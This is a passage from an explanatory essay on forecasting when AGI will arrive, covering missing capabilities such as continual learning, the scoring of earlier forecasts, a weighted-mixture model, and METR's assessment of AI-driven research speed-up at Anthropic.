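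Most new cafés run by people also fail, so losing money is weak evidence of poor planning. The neglect of strategy is stronger evidence, because strategy is the top level of a hierarchical plan. This suggests that AI still lacks long-range planning, although well-specified work turned out not to need much of it.

### Memory and continual learning

The best-documented claim about a missing enabler in this period is that AI lacks continual learning. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to help produce his show. They were mediocre at tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and they never improved because they lost whatever they had learned when a session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then sending them away and writing notes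 for the next student. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job on the spot as easily as a person does.

Two replies to Patel's essay correspond to the two parts of Kokotajlo's test. One *AI 2027* writer agreed that continual learning mattered but gave it even odds of arriving by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the lack of it was holding AI back at most useful tasks. He thought AI was failing at software because it was a poor agent or was confused, which more training could fix. The progress of coding agents six months later supports Greenblatt on software.

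Patel made a more precise forecast in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

So far the evidence fits that forecast. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports a test in which AIs play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially with practice, almost as much as people do. However, ten rounds of one game is a much shorter and narrower test than six months in a job.

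Developers can also try to get round the problem by leaving the model unchanged and giving it a growing collection of tools, written instructions and specialist helper agents. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests this on 802 tasks. As the collection grew, leading agents could lose the ability to do tasks they had already solved. The worst score on a standard measure of how well they kept earlier skills was minus 34.7 per cent. Agents that built up their own store of experience also adapted unevenly.

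Patel still thinks the gap is real. In November, Patel (2026) pointed out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. Yet eleven days earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) had brought his date for superintelligence forward to 2030. Early in the year, he had thought it was most of a decade away.

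The results in mathematics changed his view of who would close the gap. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he had found it very implausible that AIs without a child's ability to learn could discover the method for AGI. He now argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is good at, because a program can check many of the results, such as how well a new model predicts text it has not seen.

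The evidence for that step is mixed. METR found that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, but doing research unaided is much harder. Owen (2026) gives an early "no" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers leading agents wrote when asked to do open-ended AI research. If AI cannot soon do such research by itself, Patel's 2030 date loses much of its support, and his previous estimate of 2032 for continual learning alone looks more reasonable.

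### Data efficiency

AI companies have compensated for poor data efficiency mostly by paying for more data. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who describes companies spending billions of dollars on experts, including doctors and people with PhDs, to write questions and example answers. Companies also build practice versions of programs such as web browsers and spreadsheets. Greenblatt roughly estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime and that the largest training runs would soon use 10^27, over 3,000 times as many.

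This is affordable because a company can train a model once and then run millions of copies. It works less well for skills that only a few people need. Patel recalls a biologist who had to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that building a separate training process for every such task would not be worthwhile. Data efficiency, which AI lacks, still matters for these tasks.

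### World models

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2022 that machines need a *world model*, an internal picture of how the world works that lets them predict the results of their own actions. He thought that text alone could not supply one. That January he said that no LLM, however large, would ever learn that pushing a table also moves the objects on it, because nobody bothers to write this down. Within about a year chatbots were correctly answering questions about such cases.

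The example failed, but his broader claim is harder to settle. Wiblin had seen no more progress on world models by July 2026 than on continual learning, and coding agents became useful without such progress. Wiblin still thinks creative research may require a deeper model of the world than LLMs are developing.

Physical work is a fairer test of LeCun's view than software. Patel points out that people quickly learn to do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, so the hardware is good enough. The robots lack a controller that learns as people do, which is why companies record people picking up dishes and folding laundry in a thousand different homes. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate introduced by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil predicted that by next year AI would control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. He also expected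 AI to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop. Erdil does not expect every gap to close quickly, since his median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right about both robots and games, it will be hard to maintain that AI lacks a usable model of the physical world.

### Learning without imitation

The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of system. He argued in 2025 that nearly all their power comes from imitating human writing, so existing human knowledge limits what they can do. People don't need examples to copy. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created their own, and Byrnes doubts that an LLM trained without grammatical text would do the same. He expects a more brain-like type of AI to reach AGI with far less computing power.

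AI has passed this ceiling in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the *unit distance problem*, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin explains that the model worked through the possible ways to disprove the conjecture, and that the successful one used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. The result was new, although everything it drew on had already been published. One of Byrnes's readers had anticipated this in 2025, noting that when a computer can check a proof, an AI can learn from its own attempts as well as from human examples.

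Byrnes's position is stronger where no such check exists. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Byrnes's test was whether an AI could found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, and an AI that cannot keep a café supplied is far from passing it.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of *reinforcement learning*, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts, similarly considers LLMs about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they gain new ones, a problem Sutton calls "totally curable". His confidence deserves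 some caution because he has a company to promote. But if he is right, his criticism of LLMs is a reason to expect AGI sooner, because he claims to know how to supply what they lack.

### How many breakthroughs are missing

Many researchers believe that current AI lacks something, but they don't agree on what. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

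Respondents were not asked when they expected AGI, though people often quote this figure as evidence that it is distant. Someone could agree with the 76 per cent and still expect AGI by 2030. It is also unclear what counts as scaling up a current approach. Developers have never relied on size alone, and they added a new training method to build the reasoning models that greatly improved results in mathematics.

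Demis Hassabis has said that AGI may need one or two more major breakthroughs, and he expects it within a few years. Critics have found this inconsistent, since he also lists several problems that researchers have worked on for decades. His position is consistent if breakthroughs now come quickly. But "one or two" covers very different forecasts, since needing a second breakthrough makes AGI within five years far less likely.

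Patel's account of his changing views suggests that counts of what AI lacks tend to be too low. He writes that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. AI has since gained several abilities he had thought sufficient for AGI, including general understanding and reasoning, but AGI has not followed. He expects to say the same about continual learning in 2030. His experience combines two errors that have opposite effects on a forecast. People expect the named gaps to last longer than they do, and they don't foresee the other gaps that remain once those are closed.

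### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts for the two tests in the table were higher than most people's but far too low.

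| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
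| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

These misses partly share a cause. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have forecast too low on nearly every measure for that reason alone.

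Forecasters did better in other assessments. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasters were also close on AI research tasks, but underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. *AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 per cent of the speed it had described, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent, though it had underestimated the largest AI company's revenue.

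Todd's scoring is good evidence that forecasters were too quick to expect known difficulties to slow AI down, but it is much weaker evidence about enablers that nobody has named. If AI had a 10 per cent chance each year of running into an obstacle nobody foresaw, it would still have an 85 per cent chance of getting through 18 months without meeting one, so an uninterrupted run of that length is very weak evidence against such a risk. Much longer runs can also end, as when fusion's record triple product stopped rising after 26 years.

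The measures also favour abilities that AI companies already know how to train, because a test with automatic marking can double as training material, or at least as a model for it. An unnamed enabler is more likely to matter for work that nobody has turned into a test, which Todd's comparison cannot cover. Forecasters did better on the measures closest to such work. Most correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

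### Organisations as the bottleneck

Kapoor and colleagues explain that small effect differently. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. In their view, much of what is missing lies outside the AI. Faster drug discovery, for example, would still leave years of clinical trials, and they want researchers to ask how to speed up the trials instead of treating them as fixed.

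Patel rejected this kind of explanation in December 2025, calling it an excuse for models that lacked the necessary abilities. He borrowed an argument from Byrnes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost at once, and said an AI with human abilities should fit in even faster because it could read a company's entire records in minutes. He also argued that companies would gladly pay trillions of dollars a year for such workers. AI still falls far short of that standard, because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars, hundreds of times more than $100 billion.

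Patel's argument works well for office jobs, where an employer can hire whoever is most useful, but poorly for medicine, where the most brilliant immigrant chemist still has to wait for clinical trials. Each explanation could therefore be true of different industries, and even AGI would change some industries slowly, as factories were slow to gain from the electric motor.

Kapoor and colleagues blame organisations in part, but they also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Their evidence for a gap is good, but it is less clear that the gap is growing. In July Wiblin found no test that showed whether AI was improving faster at easily checked tasks or at open-ended ones, because nobody has a common scale for the two. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly as new models appear, which would at least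 show how fast AI is improving at open-ended tasks.

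## Combining the methods into one AI forecast

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether AI lacks anything essential for AGI, so a forecaster has to allow for several answers at once. The simplest way is a *weighted mixture*. The forecaster lists the possibilities, gives each one a probability (its weight), and makes a separate forecast on the assumption that it is true. Adding these forecasts in proportion to their weights gives the overall chance of AGI within *x* years:

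w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + w₃F₃(x)

Here w₁ is the weight on the first possibility, and F₁(x) is the chance of AGI within *x* years if that possibility is true. The possibilities must not overlap, and the weights must add up to 100 per cent.

### An illustrative mixture

Suppose a forecaster in late 2026 sees a 40 per cent chance that nothing is missing and developers can reach AGI by continuing as they are, a 35 per cent chance that one named enabler is missing, such as continual learning, and a 25 per cent chance that AGI needs an enabler nobody has named. The forecaster gives the first two cases constant hazard rates, with median times to AGI of three and six years. For the third, the forecaster applies Lindy's law to the nine years that have passed without a successor to the transformer. The weights and the first two medians are illustrative.

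| What is missing | Weight | Median (years) | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 3 | 50% | 90% |
| One named enabler | 35% | 6 | 29% | 69% |
| An unnamed enabler | 25% | 9 | 25% | 53% |
| Mixture | 100% | 4.7 | 37% | 73% |

Of the 37 per cent chance within three years, the first possibility contributes 20 percentage points, the second about 10 and the third about 6. The mixture also gives a one in ten chance of AGI within eight months, more than half of which comes from the case where nothing is missing. There is a one in ten chance that AGI takes more than 22 years, and about 70 per cent of that comes from the case of the unnamed enabler.

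The mixture probably puts too much probability on early dates. If developers can reach AGI just by continuing their current work, they will do so in many small steps, so the possible arrival dates should cluster together instead of leaving a sizeable chance in the first few months. The Lindy's law estimate also covers only the time until the unnamed enabler is discovered, not the time needed to turn it into AGI or to find a named enabler that might also be missing.

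### What should move the weights

Updating the mixture means multiplying each weight by the chance of what happened if that possibility were true, then rescaling the weights to add up to 100 per cent. If three years pass without AGI, which had a chance of 50, 71 and 75 per cent under the three possibilities, the weights become about 31, 39 and 30 per cent. If ten years pass without AGI, they become 15, 41 and 44 per cent, and the unnamed enabler is the most likely explanation.

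The weights change slowly if nothing happens, but an event such as a change in a trend can move them faster. Suppose the forecaster thinks a marked slowdown in the main measures of AI progress over the next year has a 10 per cent chance if nothing is missing, 30 per cent if a named enabler is missing, and 40 per cent if an unnamed one is. If the slowdown then happens, the weights on these three cases become about 16, 43 and 41 per cent, and the chance of AGI within three years falls from 37 to 31 per cent.

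Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. That makes it more likely that no enabler is missing. But reasoning models were an enabler that Cotra had not named in her 2020 model, so the same evidence suggests that unnamed enablers exist and can arrive quickly.

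A combined trend can also change pace when none of its components does. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total sped up simply because Anthropic made up a growing share of it.

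The weights should also change when an AI passes a benchmark and the expected capability doesn't follow. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in METR's measure at about tenfold a year and argues that this needs explaining. One explanation is that the pace is temporary, and another is that AIs could reach the top of METR's and Epoch's benchmarks without reaching AGI. If AIs do that, it becomes much less likely that no enabler is missing. The weight removed from that possibility should go to a named enabler if someone can explain why the AI still fails at the work, and to an unnamed one if nobody can.

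If developers supplied the named enabler tomorrow, the 35 per cent assigned to its absence would move to the first possibility. The chance of AGI within three years would rise only from 37 to 44 per cent, because developers would still need a median of three years to finish and the chance of an unnamed gap would be unchanged. Patel's experience suggests that the latter chance might even rise, since he kept noticing new gaps as the old ones closed.

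### Adjusting by hand for the unknown

Forecasters rarely write down a mixture like this. They usually run a model that assumes no key enabler is missing, then adjust its answer by judgement. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives both the model's answers and the forecasters' adjustments.

Lifland moved his forecast for the Automated Coder later to allow for unknown mistakes and limitations, but by less than in 2025 because the new model had been tested more. Halstead lowered the model's 70 per cent probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent, and its probability of nearly 90 per cent by January 2035 to 80 per cent.

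Halstead did not say how he arrived at these figures. Lindy's law gives a 27 per cent chance of a successor to the transformer by January 2030 and 48 per cent by January 2035. Mixing those odds with the model's output reproduces both of his adjusted figures if the unnamed enabler gets a weight of a little under a quarter. That is a much larger allowance than the 5.5 months Lifland gave to unknown gaps in 2025. It may be too large, because an Automated Coder can probably do without some of the abilities that AGI needs.

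Halstead also made adjustments in the other direction. The model did not account for a test in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments, on tasks with checkable answers. He expected more spending on data centres than the model assumed. For the time between an Automated Coder and AI that beats top experts at almost everything, he set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations, in case unknown steps have to happen one after another. He set a maximum too, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, because AI might speed up chip production.

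Halstead was right to adjust both ways, because a forecast can be wrong by being too late, as Cotra's was. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander criticises what he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, in which people notice that a forecast might be wrong and conclude that they can go on expecting nothing unusual.

An unforeseen obstacle takes weight from the earlier possibilities in the mixture, while an unforeseen route adds a second way to reach AGI under every possibility, so AGI arrives as soon as either the expected path or the new one succeeds. Suppose there is a constant 3 per cent chance each year that someone finds a shortcut needing none of the missing parts. The chance of AGI within three years rises from 37 to 42 per cent, and the chance within ten from 73 to 80. The date by which AGI is 90 per cent likely moves much more, from over 22 years away to less than 16,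 because a shortcut has the most time to appear when the expected path is slow. Unforeseen routes can therefore shorten a forecast, especially a long one, which supports Yudkowsky's objection to dates in the 2050s. They make much less difference to someone who already expects AGI in three years, for whom unforeseen obstacles matter more.

Hand adjustments have a short and mixed record. The time Lifland added in 2025 still looked right in August 2026, but within three months new evidence suggested that even the unadjusted model's forecast had been too slow.

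### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The new evidence came from METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. An AI that does research might find missing enablers sooner than people would.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, which took no payment, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

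The main published measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's scores on it have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

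Cotra explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of researchers' work. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and if that matters as much as their labour, the speed-up to labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up to algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the change is due to AI, she squares a range of 2 to 3 and gets 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the new pace takes still more help from AI. She tentatively estimates that researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

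Her estimate is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, but that agreement adds little support. In May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, broad questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly how the company's survey was worded and how long people spent answering it.

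In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that researchers therefore get more than twice as much done, if each line is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. One reader of Kwa's post considered the case in which everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck. Someone who spends half their time coding could then at most double their output, however fast the coding became, and would have no use for eight times the code. So either the bottleneck is not strict or much of the extra code is worth less. For example, a company might test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

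The strongest objections concern the public evidence. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others'. Different analyses of the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. METR has said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

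A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), adds some support. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though most other measures were still behind it. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had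 been less than 4 per cent.

They now forecast that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

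| Method | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of the speed-up to their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | During 2027 |
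| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's figure | February 2027 |

The six methods are only partly independent, because most of them rely on figures from Anthropic. If those figures are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong at once. Some of the simple extrapolations may give dates that are too late, though, because they leave out any further speed-up from automation.

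The last method, the earliest of the six, keeps only the simulated futures in which AI already speeds up progress by 1.7 times. This resembles the updating rule for the mixture, but it treats METR's estimate as certain, although METR itself allowed for anything from 1.3 to 3. Suppose the model gave a 96 per cent chance to a speed-up of 1.2 and a 4 per cent chance to one of 1.7. Even if METR's evidence were ten times as likely under a speed-up of 1.7, the chance of that speed-up would rise only to about 29 per cent. Someone who trusted the old model should therefore have changed their forecast much less than this method does.

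But there were good reasons to doubt the old model. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that forecasters should have changed their minds before METR's assessment, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the companies had been describing rapid acceleration for months. Lifland and colleagues looked for where their model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Until someone finds out, filtering the model's simulations can correct its settings but not a fault in its design, such as the lack of a term for an enabler that nobody has named.

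Nine days later, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He argues that when progress is speeding up, small differences in the rate of acceleration produce large differences in the date.

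### Whether the speed-up reaches the missing enabler

METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, but finding an enabler nobody has named is a poorly specified one. In the mixture, if AI makes every kind of search twice as fast, the chance of AGI within three years rises from 37 to about 58 per cent, and within ten years from 73 to 88. If AI speeds up only the case where nothing is missing, the chances rise to about 47 and 77 per cent.

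A named enabler probably falls between the two. AI agents would be good at a search like Szilard's, which had an exact test and a fixed list of candidates, but they would help much less if the list were wrong. A fast and thorough search can also find an enabler that nobody was looking for, as Szilard's might have done with uranium. METR's staff found AI weak at judgement and at designing useful new tests, which suggests giving the unnamed case much less than the full speed-up. The mathematical results of 2026 are a reason to give it some speed-up, because an AI found routes that experts had missed.

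### What the April 2026 review recommends

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review published in April 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They think this agreement strengthens the case for earlier dates, but it does so only to the extent that the methods draw on different evidence.

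The review also shows how much a date depends on the definition. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. A mixture should therefore use one definition throughout, because combining the weight on a missing enabler from one definition with the date from another gives a meaningless answer.

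Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around a single date. Military planners, for example, prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to be conditional on choices, since an official cannot tell from a bare 20 per cent chance whether a particular policy would change it. The American fusion plan of 1976 was conditional in this way.

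They ask governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. Their examples include AI completing several-week software projects by itself and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second may happen soon. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

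For the forecasts themselves, they want organisations independent of the AI companies to test influential models and compare them with results. They also want tests of AI to be renewed continually, since leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years. They think yearly assessments are too infrequent if AGI might arrive in the late 2020s, and want the AI companies to track how much of their own research AI does. METR's assessment was an early version of this tracking, and its redactions illustrate a difficulty predicted in the review, that competing companies are reluctant to share such figures.

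An unusual weakness of the review is that language models wrote most of the text, which its human authors then checked and revised. They say they found no systematic bias, but they acknowledge that the models might share blind spots.

### Planning for an early and a late date

A planner who uses the illustrative mixture has to prepare for a 37 per cent chance of AGI within three years and a 27 per cent chance that it takes more than ten. The median is a little under five years, but a plan built around that date would suit neither case.

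Many decisions don't require an exact probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of harm, but only if AGI arrives within three years. It is worth buying if the chance of AGI by then is above 10 per cent. A forecaster who raised the weight on an unnamed missing enabler from 25 to 50 per cent, and lowered the weight on nothing being missing by the same amount, would still put that chance at 30 per cent. Lifland and Mowshowitz disagree about 2027, but both would buy the precaution.

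The chance that AGI arrives early is a reason to begin slow preparations without waiting for better evidence. If a government needs four years to set up an agency that can inspect advanced AI, and starts now, the mixture gives a 45 per cent chance that AGI arrives before the agency is ready. If it waits two years first, the chance rises to more than 57 per cent. Sarma and colleagues distinguish such cases from workforce policy, which can respond to job losses as they appear, and from investment in innovation, which should continue whatever the forecast.

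The chance of a late date limits how much anyone should rely on an early one. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it fails when the crucial events take longer. An agency staffed entirely by people on two-year emergency loans would have the second flaw, because it would lose its experts just as they were needed if those events took longer.

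Planners should also not stop preparing if three years pass without AGI. In the mixture, the chance of AGI in the following three years would still be about 33 per cent, only four points lower than the three-year chance at the start.
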